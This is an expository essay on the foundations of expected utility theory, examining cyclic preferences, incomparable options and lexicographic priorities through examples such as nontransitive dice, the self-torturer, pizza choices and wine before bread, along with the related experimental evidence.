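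This is good advice for the broker, but it doesn't show that she has cyclic preferences over lotteries. She cares about the reward, and an ordinary utility function can assign 1 to getting it and 0 to not getting it. Picking A gives her a 2/3 chance of the reward when the alternative is B and a 4/9 chance when it is C, so "A" is a different lottery in the two choices. Someone who keeps what her die pays can't use this defence.

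Fishburn has a more extreme example, in which the prize depends on which of four equally likely states occurs.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| G | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| H | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| K | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

F pays more than G in three of the four states, and the same is true of G over H, H over K, and K over F. But all four options give the same prizes with the same probabilities, so expected utility theory treats them as the same lottery. A person who prefers F to G cares about which state brings which prize. Someone who dreads the regret of missing out on $3,000 might have the opposite preferences, choosing G over F, H over G, K over H, and F over K.

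### Steps too small to matter

Cycles can also arise from ignoring small differences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer treats a gap of up to 3 IQ points as a tie and then hires whoever has more experience. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Ben has 123 and four years, and Cat has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cat because of their experience, but Cat to Ann because Cat's IQ is 6 points higher. A critic would say that an imprecise score is still some evidence, so even a 3-point gap should count for a little.

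The philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer is harder to dismiss. A man wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may go up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never go back down. Each step seems worth taking, so he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. But at 1,000 he is in agony, and he would give back all $10 million to return to 0.

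The self-torturer's preferences track what he can feel, and a critic has to say that at least one of the thousand is mistaken. Suppose the harm of the whole climb is the sum of the harms of its steps. Avoiding the whole climb is worth more than $10 million, so the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm. At least one step must therefore do more harm than his $10,000 payment makes up for, even if he can't tell which. The natural reply is that pain matters only because of how it feels, so a step he can't feel does no harm.

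But he can tell setting 1,000 from setting 0, so there is a lowest setting that he can tell from 0. The step to that setting changed something he can detect, even though he noticed nothing when he took it. This weakens the reply, but it doesn't prove that this step, or any other, was worth more than $10,000 to avoid. Quinn thought that the man's preferences could be reasonable, and that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

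### Noise and true cycles

Tversky designed five gambles to identify people who ignore small differences. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked much alike. In a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, Tversky selected eight who mostly took the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing the two extremes. These eight then chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

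If we say a student prefers whichever gamble she chooses more than half the time, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and five of these cycles were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize at least 75% of the time in every neighbouring pair, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

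Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if she never has a cyclic preference. In their example, an academic always meets her student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three different buildings, and her order of preference is ABC after one class, BCA after another and CAB after the last. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but over many meetings she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

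Changing preferences can explain cyclic choices only up to a limit. A single transitive ordering can include at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 2. Regenwetter and colleagues tested this limit on Tversky's data and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. They also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected, using three sets of gambles. One student significantly exceeded the limit, in two of the sets. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several later studies also failed to replicate the earlier cycles, and that few of their participants followed a threshold rule like the employer's.

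However, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that this test can reject transitive preferences and miss intransitive ones. Suppose someone always prefers X to Y to Z but makes mistakes, 10% of the time when comparing X with Y or Y with Z, and 30% of the time when comparing Z with X. She then chooses X over Y with probability 0.9, Y over Z with probability 0.9, and Z over X with probability 0.3. These add up to more than 2, so she fails the test although her preferences are transitive. A person who spends a third of her time in one cycle, a third in the reverse cycle and a third in a transitive ordering passes easily.

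Butler and Pogrebna offered gambles modelled on the dice to 100 students at the University of Warwick, who made each choice twice. In the set that produced the most cycles, X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3, Y paid £10 for sure, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5. In the first round, 59 students preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. If each student had drawn a new transitive ordering for every choice, we would expect at most 8/27 of them, or about 30%, to show any one cycle. May's result, 17 students out of 62, is just within this limit. Across ten sets of gambles, about 26% of the answers were cyclic.

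Surprisingly, most of these cycles ran opposite to the direction that choosing the likely winner would produce. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated choices to estimate how often people made mistakes. He found convincing evidence of true cycles in three of the eleven sets of gambles, all in this opposite direction, and estimated that 51% of the students had a true cycle in the set where such cycles were most common. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original findings.

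Pairwise choices like these also may not reflect a single stable preference. In the most successful set, students chose Z over the sure £10 about 64% of the time when those were the only options. But when they had all three options, they put the sure £10 first 48.5% of the time and Z first only 17.5% of the time.

In his 2021 experiment, Birnbaum gave 22 people each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. He treated a change of answer within a session as a mistake and allowed for true changes of preference between sessions. Most people's choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

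*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preference from noise. People choose more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when noise can most easily change the choice, so mistakes tend to be slow. Suppose that, for every time limit, a person chooses x within the limit at least as often as y, and more often for some limits. The paper proves that she prefers x, whatever the distribution of the noise, as long as the noise averages zero and stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

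They applied this to two earlier experiments with 60 and 30 participants. The method could settle every comparison in 21% of the possible circles of options in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. On average, 19% and 14% of these were true cycles. For example, one person preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance to the 41% chance. In the most common cycles, the person likewise made a series of small trade-offs but reversed them when they were added together, much as the self-torturer would like to do. So noise explains many apparent cycles, including most of Tversky's, but probably not all of them.

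### Numbers for pairs

Assigning a number to each option cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, but assigning a number to each pair of options can. Let v(x, y) be positive when the person prefers x to y, negative when she prefers y to x, and zero when she is indifferent, with v(y, x) = −v(x, y). For the dice, let v(x, y) be the probability that x beats y minus the probability that y beats x. Then v is 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9 for Red against Green, Green against Blue, and Blue against Red.

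An ordinary utility function is the special case in which v(x, y) + v(y, z) + v(z, x) = 0 for every three options (*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, 2024). If we fix an option z and let u(x) = v(x, z), the equation gives v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). For the dice the sum is 1/3, so no such u exists. The sum can also differ from zero without a cycle. If v(x, y) = 3, v(y, z) = 3 and v(z, x) = −5, the sum is 1, but the person prefers x to y, y to z and x to z.

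Fishburn extends this to lotteries. He averages v(x, y) over all the pairs of outcomes that two lotteries could produce, weighting each pair by the product of the two outcomes' probabilities. If v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), this average is the difference in expected utility. If v is 1 when x is the larger sum of money and −1 when it is the smaller, the average gives the dice player's rule. Fishburn believes that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences, and that the usual aversion to such preferences is unjustified.

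The dice player violates independence as well as transitivity. She prefers Red to Green. Now suppose a coin flip gives her Blue on heads and the die she chose on tails. Of the 36 equally likely pairings of a result from the Red–Blue mixture with one from the Green–Blue mixture, Red–Blue wins 16, Green–Blue wins 17 and three are ties, so she prefers the mixture with Green. Her intransitive preferences had to violate independence because, as Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) note in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, preferences of Fishburn's kind that satisfy independence are always transitive, and so reduce to expected utility.

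She can get out of the circle by picking one of the three dice at random, with equal probabilities. Against Red, this mixture gains 1/9 if it turns out to be Blue, loses 1/9 if it is Green and breaks even if it is Red, so on average it ties. It ties with Green and Blue in the same way, so she doesn't prefer any die, or any other mixture of the dice, to this mixture. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that Fishburn's representation always allows such an unbeaten mixture when the list of options is finite.

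Mira's rule for flats is different because it can satisfy independence. Suppose she compares lotteries over flats by their average rent, average journey and average floor space, and prefers whichever is better on at least two. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one shrinks the differences between their averages by the same proportion, so it never changes which lottery is better on each criterion. Her preferences are also complete and continuous, so they violate only transitivity.

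Hara and colleagues showed how to represent every preference that satisfies independence, even if it violates all three other axioms, using several groups of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as a second exactly when every group contains a function that gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. Mira has one utility function each for rent, journey and space, and her groups are the three possible pairs. She prefers B to A only if both functions in some pair favour B.

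Adding the other axioms back restricts the groups. If preferences are complete, one can choose the groups so that any two share a function, as Mira's pairs do. If preferences are transitive and continuous but perhaps incomplete, each group needs only one function, and one lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every one of these functions. With all the axioms, a single function is enough, which gives expected utility. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, obtain similar results for people who don't know the odds, using groups of probability estimates instead of groups of utility functions.

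If preferences are complete and continuous and have no strict cycles, the groups can all share one function. If the person maximises that function, she will never prefer another available option to the one she gets. Mira's three pairs have no function in common, and mixing doesn't help her, though it helped the dice player. An equal chance of each flat averages $1,000, 30 minutes and 50 m². A lottery with a 50% chance of A, 10% of B and 40% of C averages $990, 25.5 minutes and 46 m², so she prefers it. But whichever lottery over these flats she chooses, there is another she prefers.

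## Can two options be neither better, nor worse, nor equally good?

Mira's preferences over flats ran in a circle, but she had a preference between every two flats. Now suppose, using an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, that she has no preference between a mushroom pizza and an anchovy pizza, and keeps whichever one she already has. She might do this because she finds them equally good. But suppose the restaurant then takes a dollar off the mushroom pizza. Mira prefers the cheaper mushroom pizza to the full-price one, yet she still has no preference between the cheaper one and the anchovy.

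If having no preference meant equal utility, the full-price mushroom pizza would have the same utility as the anchovy, and the anchovy the same as the cheaper mushroom. The two mushroom pizzas would then have equal utility, which contradicts her preference for saving a dollar. Any improvement, however small, would break a true tie, but she still has no preference between the mushroom and the anchovy when the mushroom is a dollar cheaper. This small-improvement argument doesn't involve probability, so it rules out a ranking function as well as a utility function.

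If the two pizzas are incomparable, Mira's preferences violate completeness. If instead each is at least as good as the other, her preferences are complete but not transitive, because full-price mushroom is at least as good as anchovy and anchovy is at least as good as cheaper mushroom, but full-price mushroom is not at least as good as cheaper mushroom. In either case, no utility function can represent her preferences.

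*Why Not Subagents?* argues that this pattern is the only obstacle to a ranking function when there are finitely many options and strict preferences are transitive. Suppose Mira's preferences lack the pattern, so she never prefers one option to another when she has no preference between either of them and a third. Then if she has no preference between x and y, and none between y and z, she has none between x and z. Her options therefore fall into groups of ties, and she can rank and number the groups.

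More serious choices can have the same structure. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes a choice between two careers, one that pays more and allows a life close to family, and one that offers meaningful work. Raising the pay of the second career need not settle the choice, even for someone who would like the money.

### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Mira will eventually eat one of the pizzas, but she seems to pick it without preferring it. An economist may object that her choice reveals her preference. But if choice alone defines preference, she prefers mushroom while she holds the mushroom pizza and anchovy while she holds the anchovy.

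She may also have a ranking that she doesn't know. Perhaps anchovy is worth $3 more to her than mushroom, or $3 less, and she hasn't eaten enough of either to find out. Taking a dollar off the mushroom pizza would then leave her just as unsure. The small-improvement argument shows only that being unsure is different from being indifferent, so she could still have a utility function. This is plausible for unfamiliar food, but less so for someone who knows two careers well and has thought about them for years. Lederman doubts that more reflection would always uncover a hidden preference.

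The philosopher John Broome has argued that such cases are a form of vagueness. There may be no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain, and no exact amount of extra pay that makes one career better than another. On each way of making "better for Mira" precise, one career is better or the two are equal, but nothing determines which way is correct. An extra dollar of pay changes how the careers compare on very few of these ways.

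Ruth Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, rejects incomparability for a different reason. She argues that no two things of value are incomparable, because there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose. She calls one of these parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* accordingly reserves "incomparable" for options that stand in no relation that specifies how they compare.

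In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe parity as something like rough equality and treat it like incomparability. This is reasonable when asking whether a utility function exists, because if two careers are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so completeness still fails.

If an extra dollar doesn't settle a choice between two careers, our judgement may simply be too coarse to register a dollar. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* therefore considers versions of the argument with very large improvements, which look more promising. It would be odd to call two careers roughly equal if an extra $50,000 a year in one made no difference to the comparison.

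Bales and colleagues also argue that finite people can't be required to have complete preferences, since there are infinitely many possible outcomes and a person can only perform so many computations. This is not decisive, because a simple rule can settle infinitely many comparisons at once, as "more money is better" does. Lederman has what seems a better argument. Suppose that neither career is in fact better for Mira, that they are not equally good, and that she knows this. If someone tells her that rationality requires a preference, it is hard to see what reason she could have for forming one. (Whether traders could exploit her for lacking one is a separate question.)

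### Several utility functions

Mira has no single utility function, but she may have several. *Why Not Subagents?* lists utilities for two friends who have to share a pizza. The same numbers can describe one person who judges pizzas by two standards, such as taste and how filling they are.

| Pizza | Utility by taste | Utility by how filling it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
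| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

One lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high by both standards, and it is better when its expected utility is also higher by at least one. Pepperoni is better than mushroom, but anchovy is incomparable with both, because it is better on taste and worse on how filling it is. Pepperoni therefore corresponds to the cheaper mushroom pizza in the small-improvement argument.

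These functions also determine her preferences over gambles. Suppose a lottery gives her anchovy with probability q and mushroom otherwise. Its expected utility is 1 + 2q for taste and 2 − q for how filling it is, while pepperoni has 2 for taste and 3 for how filling it is. Pepperoni is always better on filling, and it is at least as good on taste when q is at most ½. She therefore prefers pepperoni to the lottery in that range, and has no preference when q is higher.

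Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that part of expected utility theory holds without completeness. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and a person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a mild form of continuity. Then there is a single utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever she prefers A to B, and the same expected utility whenever she considers them equally good. But A can also have a higher expected utility than B when she neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

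In the pizza example, adding the two columns gives such a function, with 3 for mushroom, 5 for pepperoni and 4 for anchovy. If Mira maximises it, she will never take an option when a better one is available. But the function ranks anchovy between the other two, which her preferences do not, and other functions would work equally well. Let w be the weight on taste and 1 − w the weight on how filling the pizza is. Anchovy comes last if w is below ⅓, in the middle if w is between ⅓ and ⅔, and first if w is above ⅔. Pepperoni always ranks above mushroom.

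To recover Mira's preferences exactly, we need the whole set of functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the following theorem in 2004, which Leonetti (2022) sets out in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*. With finitely many outcomes, some set of utility functions represents a preference by unanimity, as Mira's two functions represent hers, if and only if the preference is transitive, satisfies independence and a continuity condition, and counts every lottery as at least as good as itself.

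The set is unique apart from changes that cannot affect unanimity. For example, we could add the sum of Mira's two functions to her set, because whenever both functions rank two options the same way, their sum ranks them that way too.

The continuity condition in this theorem requires that if pA + (1−p)B is at least as good as pC + (1−p)D for values of p that approach a limit, it is also at least as good at the limit. This differs from the continuity axiom that expected utility theory uses.

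Mira satisfies this condition but violates the original axiom. She prefers pepperoni to an even chance of mushroom or anchovy, which has expected utilities of 2 and 1.5, and she prefers that even chance to cheese. The original axiom requires her to still prefer pepperoni to the even chance when pepperoni carries a small enough risk of getting cheese instead. But any risk of cheese lowers the expected utility for taste below 2, so she no longer has a preference between the two options.

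Leonetti extends the theorem to infinitely many outcomes that can be numbered first, second, third and so on, provided each lottery has finitely many prizes. He also proves that the theorem fails when the outcomes cannot be numbered this way, as with all possible real amounts of money. For a continuous range of outcomes, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's own theorem needs a stronger continuity condition.

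### Apples and oranges

Representing preferences with a set of utility functions has some surprising consequences for gambles. Caspar Hare described one in 2010, restated here with pizza. A fair coin toss determines what Mira gets. The first gamble gives her mushroom on heads and anchovy on tails. The second gives her anchovy and a dollar on heads, and mushroom and a dollar on tails. However the coin lands, she has no preference between what she would get from the two gambles.

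Bales and colleagues hold that Mira may therefore choose either. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits any action whose result is no worse than the alternatives in every state of the world. But the second gamble offers the same chances of the same pizzas as the first, plus a dollar, so it has higher expected utility on every one of her utility functions. If we swapped heads and tails in the second gamble, it would be a dollar better whichever way the coin landed. Mira doesn't care which side of the coin brings which pizza, so it seems she should choose the second gamble.

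*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives a harder case, in which swapping heads and tails doesn't help. A consumer has some apples and some oranges and always wants more of each. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, so (0, 0) is what she has now. She has no preference between (0, 0) and (4, −2), or between (0, 0) and (−2, 4). A fair coin could decide which of these two trades she makes. Should she prefer the coin flip to keeping what she has?

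On average, the flip gains her one apple and one orange, and she would certainly accept (1, 1). But she will make one of two trades, not receive the average, and she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has. Lederman states this second line of thought as an axiom, Negative Dominance: if a person strictly prefers lottery f to lottery g, then she strictly prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g.

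This is hardly controversial for complete preferences. If she prefers no outcome of f to any outcome of g, completeness implies that every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, so it would be perverse to prefer f.

One might deny that the flip is as good as its average. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) has the same average but is a very different gamble, because its good result is good in both fruits. Lederman therefore makes the weaker assumption that the agent finds a gamble exactly as good as its average if it varies only the number of apples or only the number of oranges. This means that she values each extra apple as much as the last, and likewise each extra orange, and is neutral about risk. Together with independence, this assumption still leads to a preference for the flip.

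| Equally likely results (apples, oranges) | Compared with (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | exactly as good |
| (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | better |
| (4, −2), (−2, 4) | better |

The first lottery is an even mixture of two gambles. In one you win or lose four apples, and in the other you win or lose four oranges. Each gamble is exactly as good as (0, 0), so by independence the mixture is too. The second lottery is the same as the first, but with four oranges added to the result (−4, 0) and four apples added to (0, −4). Both changes are improvements, so by independence the second lottery is better than the first, and therefore better than (0, 0).

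The third lottery comes from grouping the second one's results in pairs. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) brings four oranges for certain and loses two apples on average, so it is exactly as good as (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2). By independence, the second lottery is exactly as good as the third, the coin flip between the two trades. The consumer must therefore prefer the flip to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

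The result depends little on the details. Lederman proves versions of it for people who dislike risk or value each additional apple less, and for people who do have preferences about lopsided trades, such as a hundred apples for one orange.

A set of utility functions helps show why independence has this result. Suppose each of the consumer's functions values an orange at r apples, with r ranging from a third to three. The trade (4, −2) is worth 4 − 2r apples, which is a gain only if r is below 2. The trade (−2, 4) is worth 4r − 2, which is a gain only if r is above ½. Each trade is therefore a gain under some of her functions and a loss under others. But the flip is worth 1 + r on average, which is positive for every r, so under every function the gain from one trade outweighs any loss from the other.

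Those who keep independence can therefore reject Negative Dominance. Lederman finds the resulting preference strange. The consumer has no preference between keeping her fruit and making either trade. But if she is instead offered a coin toss to choose between the trades, she must prefer the toss, although she has no fondness for tossing coins.

How strange this is depends on why she had no preference. If r has a definite value that she doesn't know, the flip is a good bet whatever that value is. Lederman suggests a similar defence for those who think that incomparability is vagueness, since the flip could be determinately better than what she has now even though neither trade is. But if the two fruits are truly incomparable, r has no correct value, and it is less clear why she should care that the flip is better on every possible value.

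The alternative is to keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. In Lederman's theory, a lottery is as good as its average whenever the person can compare all of its outcomes with each other. The person therefore takes an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) but need not prefer an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4). Lederman proves that the theory is consistent with Negative Dominance and with always preferring better chances of better outcomes, so on his theory the person should take the dollar in Hare's case.

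The drawback is that two gambles can each be exactly as good as some outcome, while an even mixture of the gambles is not as good as an even mixture of the outcomes. Lederman admits he has no explanation for this. The usual reasons for violating independence come from an aversion to risk, but his consumer is not averse to risk.

One could also restrict which options may be incomparable. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied preferences for which, if two options are each incomparable with a third, so is any mixture of the two. With such preferences, the consumer would have to rank at least one of her trades against what she has. If she treats the two fruits alike, she can't rank one trade and not the other, so she would have to rank both.

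Finally, one could conclude that preferences should be complete after all. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues that a person's ranking of possible lives must be complete, by combining Negative Dominance with a principle about giving several people better prospects. Lederman thinks his own puzzle is only weak evidence for completeness, because it arises in comparing gambles and he sees no reason why that should bear on whether, of any two lives, one is at least as good as the other. He ends *Of marbles and matchsticks* undecided between the responses.

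### Testing for incomparability

Experimenters have trouble telling incomparability from indifference, because someone who has to choose will pick an option either way. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. One menu counted for payment. People who had selected everything on it got a random item from it. The others chose again, and lost money if they switched to something they hadn't selected before.

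For 100 of the 138 people, removing at most 15 of the 50 choices made the rest consistent with a ranking function. Of these 100, 83% had at least one tie, and on average they had more than three. But the method counts selecting two items as indifference, and a person who found them incomparable might also select both. Adding a pound to one of the items would help separate indifference from incomparability, since it should break a tie.

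Another approach is to let people postpone the choice. Someone who is indifferent between the options has no reason to pay for a delay, but someone who can't compare them might. *Are preferences incomplete?* reports an early experiment that looked for people who wanted to keep their options open. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of money lotteries, five times each, and let them avoid or delay any choice at a small expected cost.

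Participants seldom postponed a choice, and did so mostly when the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly superior. About a quarter of them chose consistently with a ranking function in all 75 decisions, and about half of these revealed at least one tie. People became much more consistent with practice, and the share whose choices fitted expected utility without ties nearly doubled, to 40% in the last round. But they postponed about as often as before, so unfamiliarity with the task was probably not the only reason. They could still have postponed because choosing took effort or because they doubted their own ranking.

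In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of their participants made choices that can't satisfy both completeness and a weak form of independence that applies only to mixtures with a sure outcome. This result alone doesn't show which condition fails.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) provide the most direct evidence in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. They let people rank gambles without having to compare every pair, and based the payments on preferences estimated from these rankings. About 40% of participants expressed some incompleteness, though not often. Incompleteness was about as common among people with precise beliefs about the odds as among people with imprecise ones, and it also appeared when the odds were known, so imprecise tastes seem to be the main cause.

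Participants chose less consistently when Nielsen and Rigotti forced them to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti estimate that up to 98% of participants had incomplete preferences when indirect signs are also counted. The 40% figure is easier to interpret because inconsistent choices can also come from mistakes, as they did in many of the experiments on cycles.

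## Can one good matter more than any amount of another?

The preferences in the last two sections violated transitivity or completeness. Suppose now that Mira can rank all her options without going round in a circle. She prefers green socks to red ones, but she would not accept any added risk of death, however small, to get them. (The socks come from *VNM expected utility theory*, where immortality is at stake instead of survival.)

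A woman will either live or die, and will wear either green or red socks, which gives four outcomes. She ranks living in green best, then living in red, dying in green and dying in red, so the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking. She compares lotteries by her chance of survival, and considers the chance of green socks only when the chances of survival are exactly equal.

No utility function represents this ranking of lotteries, for the same reason that none represented her refusal to accept any risk of rain. She would stay in the red pair rather than go to fetch the green one, however close to 1 her chance of surviving the trip. Living in the red pair would therefore need at least as much utility as living in the green pair, but she prefers the green.

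She violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. Independence holds, as it did for her rule about flats, because mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks their differences in survival and colour but reverses neither difference.

Continuity can also fail because something is too good, as in an example from *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*. A patient can do nothing and die within weeks, or undergo surgery that brings either a long and happy life or immediate death. Suppose he prefers a few more weeks to immediate death, but chooses surgery whenever it has any chance of success. Continuity requires surgery to be worse for him than the few weeks if its chance of success is small enough, so his preferences violate it. Giving the long life ordinary infinite utility explains his choice, but it also makes surgery with a 1% chance of success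 as good as surgery with a 99% chance, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinity.

### Wine before bread

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when one good has strict priority over another, there may be no utility function that even ranks the options correctly. Suppose a drinker prefers any extra drop of wine to any amount of bread, and prefers more bread when the wine is equal. Both goods come in any quantity, including fractions of a glass or loaf. His preferences are complete and transitive and involve no risk, but no such function can represent them.

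Suppose a function f gave higher values to the options he prefers. For each amount of wine, f would be higher with one loaf than with none, leaving a gap between the two values. The gaps for different amounts of wine could not overlap, because he prefers more wine without bread to less wine with a loaf. Every gap contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers), so we could give each amount of wine its own rational number. But we can arrange the rational numbers in an infinite list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list contains all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore more amounts of wine than rational numbers, so f does not exist.

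If wine comes only in whole bottles, a ranking function exists. With b loaves of bread, the number of bottles plus b/(1 + b) ranks everything correctly, because the bread never adds as much as one bottle. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the general condition. Complete and transitive preferences have a ranking function exactly when there is a list of options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that whenever x is better than y, some option on the list is no better than x and no worse than y. Fishburn concedes that this condition has no simple intuitive meaning.

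Mira's lotteries have the same structure as the wine and bread. Her chance of survival and her chance of green socks can each take any value from 0 to 1, and she always puts survival first. No ranking function of any form can therefore represent her preferences over lotteries. Judging lotteries by their worst result also violates continuity, but if there are finitely many outcomes, a ranking function with finitely many values can represent it.

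### Utilities in order of importance

In the early 1950s, Melvin Hausner worked out what form expected utility takes without the continuity axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state his theorem for utilities that are lists of numbers. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, one can give each outcome such a list and average each entry separately over a lottery's outcomes. The better of two lotteries is the one with the higher average in the first entry where they differ. This is called lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words in the same way.

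Mira needs two entries, one for survival and one for socks. Living in green gets (1, 1), living in red (1, 0), dying in green (0, 1) and dying in red (0, 0). The averages for a lottery are then her probabilities of surviving and of wearing green socks. A lottery with a 90% chance of survival and a 30% chance of green scores (0.9, 0.3), which beats (0.89, 1). With m outcomes, m − 1 entries are always enough, and the continuity axiom reduces them to one.

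We can alter these lists in slightly more ways than ordinary utilities without changing the ranking they represent. We can rescale each entry, and also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, adding five times the survival entry to the socks entry leaves Mira's ranking the same, because the socks entry matters only when survival is equal.

The list can also be written as a single number. Let ε be positive but smaller than every positive real number, and score each lottery by its chance of survival plus ε times its chance of green. No finite number of ε's adds up to even a millionth. With real numbers, enough copies of any positive number exceed any other. This is the Archimedean property, which gave the axiom its other name. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove that numbers that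 include such tiny quantities can represent any complete, coherent preferences over a suitably rich set of gambles. Preferences are coherent, roughly, if no finite set of trades, each acceptable to the person, adds up to a loss.

Utilities can include powers of an infinitesimal ε and of 1/ε, which helps when there are infinitely many ranks. For example, outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on might each take strict priority over all the earlier ones. No rank is the highest, so a list of utilities in order of priority would have no first entry. But if xₙ has utility 1/εⁿ, the expectation of any lottery with finitely many prizes has a largest term, and we can compare lotteries by their largest terms first.

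Shakerinava and colleagues want to use strict priority to specify goals for machines that must above all avoid some unsafe outcome. They compare it with two common alternatives for finding a short path around a danger zone. Both alternatives, a fixed penalty for risk and a small maximum allowed risk, give a path that cuts through the zone if this saves enough distance. Strict priority gives the shortest of the safest paths. It also satisfies independence, while a maximum allowed risk violates it, as the rule about a 5% chance of ruin does. They admit that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

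### Would the socks ever matter?

*VNM expected utility theory* argues that giving up continuity changes very little. If the green socks are at the back of the drawer, reaching for them takes a second longer and changes Mira's chance of survival by a tiny amount, up or down. Any such difference overrides the colour. Unless she knows the chances are equal, she should keep thinking about survival instead of choosing the socks she likes. The survival entry behaves like an ordinary utility function and determines nearly all her decisions.

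The essay's best exception is a deadline. Suppose two online auctions for socks end at the same moment, and Mira can bid in only one. If she hasn't worked out which purchase is safer by the time she must bid, she can reasonably bid on the green pair.

Ties may be more common than this suggests. The probabilities in a lottery are Mira's own, and she may have no reason to think one of two pairs on a shelf is more dangerous than the other. She then gives them the same chance of killing her and chooses by colour. But even a faint rumour that green dye is dangerous would break the tie in favour of red.

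The essay also proposes keeping the four axioms and reading "preference" as "strong preference in a given context". When only socks are at stake, Mira has an ordinary utility function for colours. When her life is at stake too, she counts as indifferent between colours, which means only that she won't give up any chance of survival to get a colour she prefers. This makes expected utility theory usable in both contexts but doesn't produce a single utility function for all her preferences.

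A more serious objection to strict priority is that people routinely accept tiny risks of death for trifles. Suppose the green socks are in a shop across town, and the trip adds a one-in-fifty-million risk of death. If Mira knowingly goes just for the colour, then green is worth at least a fifty-millionth of the difference between living and dying to her. An ordinary utility function can represent a value that small.

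One reply is that she never thought about the traffic, so we can't infer her priorities from the trip. This explains some trips, but most people would still go if reminded of the risk. Another reply is that she rounds tiny risks down to zero. But then she has given up strict priority, and if she rounds each decision separately, the ignored risks can add up to one she would never accept. A third reply is that staying at home is also dangerous, so a person who puts survival first might go out for the exercise. But then the exercise is her reason for going, and she would have to give up every holiday and dessert that didn't lengthen her life, which hardly anyone does. Strict priority is more believable when both goods are important, as with the dying patient, though even he might refuse an operation with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

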